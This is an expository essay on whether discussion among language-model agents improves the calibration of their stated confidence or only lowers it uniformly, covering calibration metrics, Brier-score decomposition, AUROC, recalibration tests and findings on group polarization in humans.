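# Does discussion among language models calibrate their confidence or only lower it?

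## What confidence means in a discussion among language models

A large language model can state its confidence in an answer as a probability that the answer is right, such as 95 percent. Since 2023, researchers have been giving several models the same question and letting each read the others' answers before the group settles on one. They mostly hope the models will correct each other's mistakes. But discussion also changes the models' stated confidence, and anyone who uses it to decide which answers to check needs to know whether it has become more accurate.

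Suppose three models receive the same exam question and choose the same answer, each with 95 percent confidence. Each then reads the reasons the other two gave and answers again. All three keep their answer, but now with 80 percent confidence.

One question can't settle whether that is an improvement, so suppose the same thing happens on a hundred questions, and the shared answer is right on 80 of them. Then 95 percent was too high and 80 percent is accurate. But if confidence fell to 80 percent on every question, a user could have got the same result by subtracting 15, and still has no way to tell which 20 answers are wrong. A more useful discussion might end with 80 answers at 90 percent confidence, of which 72 are right, and 20 answers at 40 percent, of which 8 are right. Average confidence is again 80 percent, and the confidence levels match the frequencies just as well, but now the user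 knows which answers are more likely to be wrong. If the models had instead been right on 95 of the hundred questions, the fall to 80 percent would have made them underconfident.

Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often answers are correct, so about 70 percent of answers given with 70 percent confidence are correct. Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, whatever its overall level. A discussion can improve calibration. It can also produce deflation, a fall in confidence on right and wrong answers alike with no gain in discrimination, or inflation, a rise in confidence without a matching rise in correctness. Deflation can itself improve calibration. If confidence falls to 80 percent on every answer, overconfident models can end up better calibrated, even though the new figure gives no information about any particular question.

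*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports confidence inflation in one set of experiments. Confidence rose by 5.5 points over deliberations that ended in a correct answer and by 10.5 points, to about 90 percent, over those that ended in a wrong one.

### The standard procedure

In 2023, Du and colleagues proposed an early form of the method, called multi-agent debate. It used the same prompts for every task and needed no access to a model's internals. They found that it improved mathematical and strategic reasoning and reduced false statements. Deliberation is a broader term for any procedure in which agents (the individual models in the group) read one another's answers or reasons and may then revise their own. In a strict debate, agents argue opposing sides or criticise each other, though researchers often use the word for friendlier exchanges too.

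Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, write out the standard version, which runs like this:

1. Each agent answers the question alone. If the agents are copies of one model, their answers differ only through the randomness with which the model picks its words.
2. Each agent receives all the answers from the previous round, its own included, often with the reasons behind them.
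3. Each agent answers again. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The most common answer in the last round becomes the group's answer.

Almost every part of this setup varies between experiments. Zhu and colleagues also test a version in which each agent shares a confidence from 0 to 10 along with its answer. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026) uses two agents and a single exchange, which in one variant happens only if the agents disagree. Forecasting groups usually average their probabilities instead of voting, and some systems give the transcript to a separate judge.

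This procedure can inflate confidence even when no agent contributes a good argument. Zhu and colleagues build on a mathematical model by Choi and colleagues in which each agent keeps a count for every possible answer. An agent gives an answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the agent's total count, then adds one to the matching count for each answer it sees in the round. Choi and colleagues proved that the expected share of the correct answer never changes when the agents are identical and all see the same answers.

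The share of the leading answer does change. Suppose three agents start on a yes-or-no question with a tally of one for each answer, so they put 50 percent on each. One time in four, their three answers agree, which brings the tally to four against one and puts 80 percent on the leading answer. Otherwise their answers split two to one, which puts 60 percent on it. On average the agents now put 65 percent on the leading answer, but the chance that it is right is still one half, because they have counted each other's guesses as evidence. Real models read reasons as well as answers, so they may do better than this (or worse), but the example shows why a rise in confidence after discussion proves little by itself.

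A change after discussion may not be caused by the discussion. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave exam questions to five copies of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and kept the questions on which the copies disagreed. Each copy then answered again under three conditions. When the copies didn't see each other's answers, 37 percent of answers changed. The figure was 47 percent when they saw the others' answers, and 51 percent when they also saw the reasoning. The baseline, in which copies saw no other answers, also differs between models. It was 12 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74 percent for Qwen3-Plus on the same benchmark. The paper measured changes in answers, but a study of confidence needs the same control, because a fall from 95 to 80 percent might happen whenever the model is asked a second time.

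### Three ways of reading a model's confidence

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it to write a number after its answer. This stated confidence is available from any model, including those whose owners expose only text output, and it is the easiest kind for agents to exchange.

The second way to measure confidence uses token probabilities. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can read off the probability of the letter the model chose. For longer answers, researchers often take the geometric mean of the tokens' probabilities.

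The third way to measure confidence is to ask a model the same question many times and count how often it gives the same answer. If seven of ten sampled answers agree, confidence is 70 percent. For free-form answers, researchers first group the ones that mean the same thing.

These three measures of confidence are only weakly correlated. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with token probabilities in 30 open models. Question by question, the average correlation was 0.135, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) studied five small Qwen2.5 models and found a correlation of 0.086 between raw stated confidence and the other signals, which included agreement among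 ten samples.

Part of the reason is that the three measure different things. Agreement among samples measures consistency, and a model can make the same mistake ten times out of ten. A stated number is generated text, and it changes with the form of the request. Ghosh and colleagues asked for confidence as a number, as one of five verbal labels, and as a choice between answering and passing, with 1 point for a right answer, a loss of 2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. Under those rules, answering has a positive expected score only when confidence is above two-thirds. Yet the models passed on 27 percent of the questions for which they had stated 90 or higher. These are small models from an old family, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current ones.

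Token probabilities depend on the text before the answer, which is a particular problem for discussion because it adds pages of text before the final answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. The average token confidence was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of their 20 combinations of model and dataset, the change reversed whether stated or token confidence looked better calibrated. If token confidence changes after a discussion, the added text may have changed it without making the answer better or worse.

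### Where stated confidence sits on the scale

Many models report confidence only at the top of the scale. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in three open reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Fewer than 5 percent of their sampled answers to mathematics questions carried a confidence below 0.5, and wrong answers clustered at the same few high values as right ones. The researchers then trained one model with a reward for calibration. The average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank, but the model became no better at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. This is close to deflation, though it came from training rather than discussion.

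The same pattern appears in stronger models. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, had agents answer financial questions from a folder of documents. When the folder held only relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence between 90 and 100 percent, and 83 percent of them were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 varied its confidence somewhat more, with 97 answers in that range (95 percent right) and 20 in the eighties (65 percent right). The test had only 41 questions, each asked three times. Its automatic grader also marked some correct answers wrong because of their wording, so the true overconfidence is probably smaller.

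But the clustering is far from universal. On the 200 questions of ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, Claude Opus 4.6 used the full range of the scale, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite placed nearly everything either around 25 percent, which is chance on a four-option question, or above 80. Newer models differ even more. *EarthRecord* (2026), a benchmark of questions about changes in land seen by satellite, recorded confidence from twelve models, three of which appear here:

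| Model | Runs at 0.9 or higher | Right among those | Mean confidence when right | Mean confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.1% | 84.9% | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 54.6% | 97.6% | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.9% | 100% | 0.72 | 0.57 |

The last two models use the scale very differently but separate right answers from wrong ones equally well. Both gave a randomly chosen right answer more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 79 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. Opus 5.5 is too cautious, since it was right 79 percent of the time when it gave a confidence below 0.7. A discussion that lowered every number by ten points would bring Gemini 3 Flash's confidence closer to its accuracy and move Opus 5.5's further away, so we need to know the starting level before we can call a fall in confidence good or bad.

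Clustering also limits what agents can learn from each other's confidence scores. For the Qwen and Ministral models in *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), all agents stated the same confidence in more than half of the teams, so those teams could not use confidence to decide whose answer deserved more weight. Scores can also mislead when they differ. In *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025), where a debate's final answer depends on confidence, raw scores were often no higher for the model that was right.

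### Whose confidence, and in what

The example of the three models left open what confidence the group should report. Each model ended at 80 percent, so the average is 80 percent, but a system that reports the share of votes would give 100 percent because the vote was unanimous. In such a system, each model's confidence can fall while the group's stays at 100 percent.

Neither figure is obviously correct, because the answer depends on how much the agents' evidence overlaps. Elahi and colleagues start from the case of two agents with independent evidence. If they agree, with confidences c₁ and c₂, the probability that they are right is

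c₁c₂ / (c₁c₂ + (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)).

If two agents each give the same answer with 80 percent confidence and their evidence is independent, their combined confidence should be 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 94 percent. If the second agent merely repeats the first, it should still be 80. After a discussion, the right figure is presumably somewhere in between, since each agent has read the other's reasons. Elahi and colleagues found that the formula for independent evidence gave overconfident estimates. The formula is equivalent to adding the two agents' log-odds, the logarithm of c / (1 − c), where c is an agent's confidence. They corrected it by multiplying the sum by a discount between 0 and 1, fitted on separate questions. In the example, a discount of 1 gives 94 percent, 0.75 gives 89, and 0.5 gives 80. The discount improved calibration without changing the ranking of the answers.

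Confidence on an exam question is also ambiguous because it refers to whichever answer the agent currently holds. If an agent moves from answer A at 60 percent to answer B at 70 percent, its confidence rises by ten points, but its probability for A drops to 30 percent at most. An average over such changes mixes changes in how certain the agent is with changes in which answer it holds.

A model's confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have given it. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open models the same answer either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. Confidence was 16 to 27 points higher on average when the answer appeared as the model's own reply, depending on how they asked for it. Agents in a discussion often receive their peers' answers as user messages,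 so a model that adopts a peer's answer might report a different confidence just because the answer now appears as its own.

Forecasting avoids this trouble because the event stays fixed. If the question is whether a central bank will raise interest rates by March, every agent gives a probability for that event before and after the discussion, rather than for an answer of its own. For a yes-or-no event, an agent loses confidence when its probability moves toward 50 percent from either side. A drop from 95 to 80 percent is therefore a loss of confidence, while a drop from 20 to 5 percent is a gain.

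## How to tell better calibration from uniformly lower confidence

Because lowering confidence uniformly can improve calibration, researchers have to measure calibration and discrimination separately. The common scores measure only one of these or combine them, so researchers who report a single score can easily mistake lower confidence for learning.

### The scores

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the distance between confidence and accuracy. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right. ECE is the average of these gaps, with fuller bins counting for more:

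ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|,

where N is the number of answers and n_b the number in bin b. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) credits the measure to Naeini and colleagues (2015) and uses 20 bins of equal width. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 10.

The number of bins can change expected calibration error (ECE) a lot. Suppose half the answers have a confidence of 0.65 and are right 80 percent of the time, while the other half have a confidence of 0.55 and are right 40 percent of the time. With ten equal-width bins, the halves fall into separate bins, each with a gap of 0.15 between confidence and accuracy, so ECE is 0.15. With four, all the answers fall into the bin from 0.50 to 0.75, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.60, so ECE is zero.

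The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average of (y − p)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the answer is right (or the event happens) and 0 if not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always states 50 percent scores 0.25. Some papers, including *Calibration in Context* (2026), add up the squared errors over all possible outcomes. This doubles the score for a yes-or-no event, so 0.25 in one paper can be the same as 0.5 in another.

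If an answer has a true chance q of being right and an agent states p, the expected Brier score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The agent can't affect q(1 − q), so it does best by stating exactly q. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. ECE is not strictly proper. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that a model can push its ECE toward zero by stating its overall accuracy on every question.

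The same formula leads to a decomposition of the Brier score that Allan Murphy published in 1973, for use in weather forecasting. Group together all answers with the same stated confidence P_k, and let q_k be the share of them that are right. Averaged over the groups, (P_k − q_k)² is the part of the score that comes from stating the wrong number. The rest is the average of q_k(1 − q_k). With ō for the overall share of right answers, that average equals ō(1 − ō) minus the average squared distance of the q_k from ō. So

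Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty,

where

- reliability = Σ (n_k / N)(P_k − q_k)²,
- resolution = Σ (n_k / N)(q_k − ō)²,
- uncertainty = ō(1 − ō).

The name "reliability" is confusing because a lower value is better. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, explains it as the amount the Brier score improves when each stated confidence is replaced with the share of answers in its group that were right. Resolution is how much better these corrected confidences score than stating the overall accuracy every time. Reliability is therefore the part of the score that someone could fix afterwards without looking at the questions. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) describes the general version of this split, in which the best possible correction removes the calibration error and leaves the refinement error.

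Two kinds of confidence can have the same ECE and very different resolution. Ghosh and colleagues, whose Qwen2.5 experiments compared several ways of reading a model's confidence, had registered a prediction that ECE would rank them. Ghosh and colleagues instead found values of about 0.04 for stated confidence, for agreement among samples and for a measure taken from inside the model, too close together to rank. Yet agreement among samples had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence. (These pooled figures cover somewhat different questions for each measure, so the comparison is rough.)

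AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on the order of the confidence scores. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 means confidence does not discriminate between right and wrong answers, and 1 means every right answer ranks above every wrong one.

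AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so a strictly increasing recalibration, which always maps a higher input to a higher output, can't change it. If a right answer had more confidence than a wrong one before the recalibration, it still has more afterwards. If it had less, it still has less, and ties stay ties. The share of correctly ordered pairs is therefore the same.

Most corrections in common use preserve the order of the confidences, so they leave AUROC unchanged. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) gives temperature scaling as the standard example. It divides the log-odds of every confidence by a constant. With a constant of 2, 0.95 becomes 0.81 and 0.85 becomes 0.70. Shrinking every confidence toward 50 percent also preserves the order. A correction can preserve the order even if it moves high and low forecasts by different proportions. In *Diverse Evidence,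 Better Forecasts*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) move forecasts above 30 percent halfway to 30, and lower ones only a fifth of the way. That turns 80 percent into 55 and 10 percent into 14, but no forecast overtakes another. AUROC can change when a correction creates ties, for instance by rounding, or by subtracting 0.30 from every confidence and setting negative results to zero.

### Two hundred questions

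Suppose a model answers 200 multiple-choice questions. It gives 100 answers a confidence of 0.95 and gets 80 of them right. It gives the other 100 a confidence of 0.85 and gets 40 right. Its overall accuracy is 60 percent, so the uncertainty term is 0.24. The table compares five sets of confidences for these answers.

| Confidence | Brier score | Reliability | Resolution | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
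| Before discussion: 0.95 and 0.85 | 0.3125 | 0.1125 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.708 |
| Everything cut by 0.30: 0.65 and 0.55 | 0.2225 | 0.0225 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.708 |
| 0.60 on every answer | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Best recalibration: 0.80 and 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.708 |
| Informative discussion: 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10 | 0.155 | 0 | 0.085 | 0 | 0.786 |

The 120 right answers and 80 wrong ones form 9,600 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In 4,800 of these pairs, the right answer has a confidence of 0.95 and the wrong one 0.85. Another 4,000 pairs are ties, which count as half each. The AUROC is therefore (4,800 + 2,000) / 9,600, or 0.708.

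Cutting every confidence by 0.30 makes the average confidence equal to the accuracy and lowers the Brier score from 0.3125 to 0.2225. That drop would look like a large improvement in a paper about discussion, even though resolution and AUROC don't change.

Assigning a confidence of 0.60 to every answer gives a perfect ECE but removes all information about which answers are more likely to be correct. The Brier score still falls well below its starting value, because the original confidences were so overstated that they scored worse than a constant 0.60.

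The best recalibration keeps the model's two groups of answers and sets the confidence for each to the fraction that were correct. It shows how much past results can improve calibration without any discussion. Here it widens the gap in confidence between the groups from 0.10 to 0.40. When a model's confidences cluster near the top of the scale, the best correction may spread them out as well as lower them.

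In the last row, discussion splits the second group into fifty answers that end at 0.70, of which 35 are right, and fifty that end at 0.10, of which 5 are right. The first group ends at 0.80. The model still has the same 120 right answers, but its confidence now separates 50 answers that are nearly all wrong from the rest. This is the only row with higher resolution and a higher AUROC than at the start.

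Real discussions won't leave confidences this well calibrated, so raw scores can favour a plain cut in confidence over an informative discussion. If the discussion sorts the answers in the same way but leaves the model overconfident, at 0.99, 0.95 and 0.60 for the three groups, its ECE is 0.28 and its Brier score is 0.251. Both are worse than the scores from simply cutting confidence by 0.30, which added no information. After both are recalibrated, the discussion has the better Brier score, at 0.155 compared with 0.20 for the cut.

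Researchers disagree about whether calibration or AUROC matters more. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* calls AUROC less useful for deployment, because someone acting on a stated confidence of 70 percent needs such answers to be right 70 percent of the time. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers AUROC because stated confidence is often on the wrong scale. The second view is stronger for judging a discussion, because a few hundred past results are enough to correct the scale but can't supply missing information about which answers are right.

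### Which way confidence should move

None of these scores depends on whether confidence went up or down. Whether confidence should rise or fall depends on what the agents can learn from each other.

Suppose yes and no are equally likely answers to a question before anyone looks at the evidence, and two calibrated agents each arrive at 0.70 for yes. If their evidence is independent, both should move up to about 0.845, but if they drew on the same document, both should stay at 0.70. If one agent had instead arrived at 0.70 for no, again on independent evidence, the odds would cancel and both should drop to 0.50. So calibrated agents should lose confidence when they disagree, but in this simple case they have no reason to lose any when they agree.

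Real pairs of models usually fall in between. Elahi and colleagues fitted a discount for overlapping evidence in 120 settings. The discount was below 1 in all but two, and its median was 0.65. For two agents at 0.70, that median gives a combined confidence of 0.75, about a third of the way from 0.70 to 0.845.

The starting probability matters too. Suppose a type of event happens 10 percent of the time, and two agents with independent evidence each put its probability at 30 percent. Both have found evidence that it is more likely than usual, so the pooled probability is 62 percent. The agents should now think the event is more likely than not, but if confidence is measured as distance from 50 percent, this change looks like a drop in confidence from 20 points to 12.

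All this assumes the agents start out calibrated. If agents who state 0.95 are right only 80 percent of the time, two of them with independent evidence should end at 0.94, so they could end up well calibrated by accident while barely changing their stated confidence.

### What averaging does without discussion

Averaging several forecasts improves the Brier score even if the forecasters never exchange a word. Suppose two agents give 0.9 and 0.5 to an event, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. The mean of the two forecasts is 0.7, and its squared error is 0.09. If the event hadn't happened, the figures would have been 0.53 and 0.49, which is the same gain of 0.04. The general rule is

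squared error of the mean = mean squared error − mean squared distance of the forecasts from their mean.

The gain from averaging forecasts depends only on how much they differ, not on their quality or the outcome. Li and colleagues use a version of this identity from Krogh and Vedelsby (1994) to argue that agents with identical evidence gain little from averaging, because their errors are nearly the same.

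In studies of discussion, averaging can look like learning. If the agents at 0.9 and 0.5 talk and both settle on 0.7, the average individual score improves from 0.13 to 0.09. They could get the same result by splitting the difference, without learning anything from each other's arguments.

Averaging can also make agents underconfident. In the earlier question with even odds, if each agent's evidence points the right way 70 percent of the time, independently of the other's, each agent states 0.70 or 0.30 and is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.21. They agree 58 percent of the time, and when both state 0.70, the event happens 84.5 percent of the time. Their average is still 0.70, which is underconfident. Across all cases, averaging gives a Brier score of 0.193, compared with 0.181 for agents who pool their evidence properly.

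Ranjan and Gneiting showed in 2010 that this is a general problem with averages of calibrated forecasts for yes-or-no events. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) connects it to the averaging gain, since the disagreement that improves the average's score also makes the average underconfident. Satopää and Ungar (2015) conclude that forecasters should push a weighted average away from the middle, which is called extremizing. According to Satopää (2014), Baron and colleagues (2014) gave two intuitive reasons for doing so. The first is that each forecaster is cautious because it lacks evidence that others have, as with the two agents in the example. The second is random error, since a forecast near 100 percent has much more room to err downward than upward.

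Averaging also improves discrimination. In the example, a single agent has an AUROC of 0.70 and the average of two has 0.784, because the average distinguishes cases where both agents lean the same way from cases where they split. A higher AUROC after discussion therefore doesn't by itself show that the reasons the agents exchanged helped.

### A test for discussions

These points lead to a test that a study can run whenever it has the agents' confidences from before and after the discussion, along with the correct answers:

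1. Set aside part of the questions and use them to fit a strictly increasing recalibration for the confidences from before the discussion. Fit another, of the same form, for those from after it.
2. Apply both to the remaining questions.
3. Compare the Brier scores and the AUROCs on those questions.
4. Do the same for agents that answered again without seeing their peers, and for the average of independent answers.

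If discussion only lowered every confidence score, the Brier scores from before and after discussion will match once both sets of confidence scores are recalibrated. If discussion added information, both the recalibrated Brier score and AUROC should improve. Elahi and colleagues apply a form of this test to two-agent debate, using temperature scaling to recalibrate.

The correction has to be fitted on different questions from those used for scoring, as *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) also recommends. Siegert describes how using the same questions for both can make the corrected forecasts look perfect. If nearly every answer has its own confidence value, replacing each value with the observed frequency changes it to 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones.

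The choice of recalibration formula affects the comparison. Temperature scaling can only move confidences toward or away from 50 percent, so it can't lower 0.85 to the 0.40 that the second group in the 200-question example needs. The best temperature gives a Brier score of 0.229 for the confidences before discussion and 0.219 for the same confidences after a uniform cut of 0.30. The cut therefore appears to help, although it adds no information. A formula that can both stretch and shift the log-odds brings both scores to 0.20. AUROC is a useful check here because it doesn't depend on the formula.

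With only 200 questions, the standard error of an AUROC around 0.7 is close to 0.04, so even the gain from 0.708 to 0.786 would be hard to distinguish from chance without comparing the same questions before and after discussion.

Asking a model the same question again, without showing it other models' answers, shows how much its confidence changes without discussion. To measure how much a group gains just from having several answers, we can average independent ones. For a fair comparison, the number of answers should match. Three agents that answer in two rounds produce six answers, so their result should be compared with the average of six independent answers.

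### Ceilings, second answers and switched answers

Confidence that starts near 100 percent can fall much further than it can rise, so even random changes would lower the average. In Sánchez's financial questions, GPT-5.6 Sol gave every answer at least 90 percent, so its confidence in any answer could rise by at most ten points but fall by at least ninety. Percentage points also understate changes near 100 percent. A rise from 0.95 to 0.99 multiplies the odds by about five, from 19 to 99, which is about the same factor as a rise from 0.50 to 0.84.

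High accuracy also makes AUROC less reliable, because it leaves few wrong answers to rank. If a model is right on 196 of 200 questions, moving one of its four wrong answers from the bottom of the confidence ranking to the top changes the AUROC by 0.25.

Regression to the mean can also lower confidence without any influence from peers. Suppose a model states either 0.75 or 0.95 on each question, at random. When the researcher asks again, half of the answers that started at 0.95 will get 0.75, so their average falls to 0.85. Answers that started at 0.75 rise by the same amount. A researcher who selects only confident answers, or only confident mistakes, will find a ten-point fall and may attribute it to the discussion. Asking again without peers would show that the fall happens without discussion.

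Confidence is harder to compare when a model switches answers, because the values before and after the discussion refer to different answers. In the 200-question example, the discussion left fifty answers at 0.10. On a four-option question, a model that puts 0.10 on its own answer must put at least 0.30 on one of the others, so it would normally switch. Switching changes accuracy, and the uncertainty term changes with it. If a discussion raised the number of right answers from 120 to 180 and ended with every confidence at 0.90, the Brier score would be 0.09, lower than any in the table. But the AUROC would be 0.5, because confidence would no longer help distinguish the 20 wrong answers from the right ones.

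A study can ask for a probability on every option and score the whole set, which keeps the target fixed even when agents change their answers. It can also report accuracy separately and track the probability each agent gives its original answer. Looking only at agents that kept their answers is less reliable, since they probably kept them on the easier questions.

### Bias, information and noise

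*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) separates these effects in another way, with a statistical model of forecasting called the BIN model. In its example, a forecaster gives the probability that two fair coins both land heads. Before either result is known, the right forecast is 0.25. A forecaster who learns the result of the first toss will say 0 or 0.5, and this variation is information because it correlates with the outcome. One who wrongly believes that a fair coin lands heads 60 percent of the time will forecast too high on average, which is bias. One who mistakes an unrelated toss for the first will also say 0 or 0.5, but this variation is noise because it has nothing to do with the outcome.

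In the full model, an event happens if a hidden quantity Z\* is above zero, and each forecaster has an imperfect reading, Z, of it. Z\* has a normal distribution with variance 1. Bias is the difference between the averages of Z and Z\*. Information, γ, is the covariance of Z and Z\*, and noise, δ, is the variance of Z minus γ. The forecaster doesn't know about the bias or the noise and interprets Z as if it had neither.

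Overconfidence counts as noise in this model, because random error pushes forecasts too far toward 0 and 100 percent. A fall in noise could therefore mean that a group removed random errors, or merely that it pulled every forecast toward the middle. Another quantity in the paper helps to tell these apart. A forecaster who knew about the bias and noise, and corrected for them, would do as well as an unbiased and noise-free one with information of

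γ² / (γ + δ).

Pulling all forecasts uniformly toward the middle doesn't change the corrected value. For example, an unbiased forecaster might have information of 0.30 and noise of 0.70 for events with even odds. Halving all the forecasts on the model's underlying scale lowers noise to about 0.13 and information to about 0.16, but the corrected value stays at 0.09.

Satopää and colleagues applied the model to forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015, in which the organisers randomly assigned some people to teams. Among people without training in probability, forecasts made thirty days before the outcome was known had a Brier score of 0.22 for individuals and 0.18 for team members. Less noise accounted for the largest part of the gain, followed by less bias and more information. They estimated that information rose from 0.21 to 0.32 and noise fell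 from 1.07 to 0.74. This raises the corrected value from about 0.03 to 0.10, so the teams did more than make their forecasts less extreme.

Reducing noise can also help without any discussion. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets also reduce bias and extract more information.

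The model needs many forecasts of comparable events, assumes normal distributions, and may count some systematic errors as noise because it doesn't represent them. But it also works for language models. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) used it to compare versions of a language model trained with different scoring rules as their reward. Versions with similar gains in Brier score had improved in different ways. Training on the Brier score brought the largest gain in information but reduced noise little, while training on a logarithmic score reduced noise considerably more.

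## What discussion does to confidence and opinion in human groups

Psychologists had studied group discussion for fifty years before those forecasting tournaments began, and their best-known finding is less encouraging. When people who lean the same way discuss a question, the group usually ends up further in that direction than the average of its members' starting views. This is called group polarization, although the group moves one way rather than splitting into two camps.

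Most of these experiments measured attitudes, such as how strongly someone agrees with a policy. An attitude can't be right or wrong like an exam answer, so these experiments show which way discussion shifts people's attitudes but not whether the shift is justified. A smaller set used questions with known answers and measured confidence directly.

### From the risky shift to group polarization

The research goes back to Stoner's (1961) master's thesis at MIT, *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk*, which used a questionnaire of dilemmas. In a typical dilemma, an engineer with a secure job considers a better-paid post at a new company that might fail. The respondent picks the lowest chance of the company's success, from 1 in 10 to 9 in 10, at which the engineer should take the post, or advises against the move altogether. People answered alone, then discussed the same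 dilemmas in a group and agreed on an answer. The groups tended to accept a lower chance of success than their members had, on average, when answering alone.

Psychologists called this the risky shift. It surprised them because earlier work had suggested that groups moderate their members. In the early studies, the shift also appeared in members' individual answers after the discussion, even two to six weeks later, so the members hadn't merely given way in public.

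Voting can shift a group's choice even if no member changes their mind. If three people each prefer the risky option with probability 0.7, a majority vote picks it 78 percent of the time. But voting doesn't explain every shift in human groups. In *Group Risk-Taking in a Two-Choice Situation* (1969), Zajonc, Wolosin and colleagues had 84 students predict which of two lights would come on next. One light came on 60 percent of the time and paid 1 cent for a correct prediction, and the other came on 40 percent of the time and paid 1.5 cents, so both bets were worth the same on average. The students who later formed groups chose the riskier light in 51.6 percent of trials when alone and 46.6 percent in groups of three, although majority voting should have raised the figure slightly. When the odds were 80 to 20, groups moved toward risk instead, but the change just missed statistical significance.

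So groups don't always become bolder. Moscovici and Zavalloni (1969) showed that the shift isn't limited to risk. They asked 140 boys at French secondary schools about President de Gaulle and about Americans. According to Sunstein's *Going to Extremes* (2009), participants who already liked de Gaulle liked him more after talking in small groups, and those who mildly distrusted American intentions on foreign aid came to distrust them much more. Moscovici and Zavalloni named the general pattern group polarization.

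Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, tested how discussion affects political opinions with 63 citizens of Colorado. Five groups came from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and five from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. The researchers screened out people who didn't fit their city's reputation, such as anyone in Boulder who liked Vice President Dick Cheney, but they didn't screen for views on the three issues discussed: a climate treaty, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Participants rated their agreement anonymously from 0 to 10, talked for fifteen minutes, tried to reach a group verdict, and then gave anonymous ratings again.

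Liberals became more liberal on all three issues and conservatives more conservative. For example, most of the conservatives had been neutral on the climate treaty before the discussion and strongly opposed it afterwards. Members of a group also agreed with each other much more than before. Much of that agreement came from fifteen minutes of conversation, so someone who saw only the second set of ratings might mistake it for strong evidence. The experiment can't give a precise size for the effect because it had only ten groups and no comparison group that rated the issues twice without talking.

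Sunstein finds something similar among US federal appeal judges, who sit in randomly assigned panels of three. In ideologically contested cases, judges appointed by Democratic presidents voted for the liberal side 15 percentage points more often than Republican appointees did. The gap was 34 points when judges sat only with appointees of their own party. Panel membership made no difference in cases about abortion, capital punishment or national security, and Sunstein suggests that judges' convictions on these issues are too strong for colleagues to change.

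### Persuasive arguments and social comparison

Psychologists have two main explanations for polarization. According to persuasive-arguments theory, members of a like-minded group know more arguments for their side than against it, but they don't all know the same ones. Discussion spreads the arguments, so everyone hears new reasons for what they already believed. According to social-comparison theory, people want the group's approval, so once they learn which way the others lean, they take a position slightly further in that direction.

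The theories make different predictions for a group that starts out evenly divided. The two halves should move apart if people mainly want to look good to their own side, but together if people respond to arguments, because each half hears reasons it hadn't considered. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* describes two experiments on such groups, with 455 undergraduates. The halves moved a long way toward each other, and ordinary polarization also occurred but was small by comparison. This favours the argument theory, though a wish to compromise could also bring the two sides together.

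Burnstein and Vinokur, the theory's main defenders, argued in *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* that social comparison is neither necessary nor sufficient for polarization. Their critics Sanders and Baron thought that comparison gives people the motive to shift and arguments only make the shift easier. Isenberg reviewed the experiments in 1986 and concluded that both processes occur, often together, and that arguments tend to have the larger effect. Arguments matter more when the question has a correct answer and the group wants to find it, while comparison matters more on questions of taste or value and when people answer in public.

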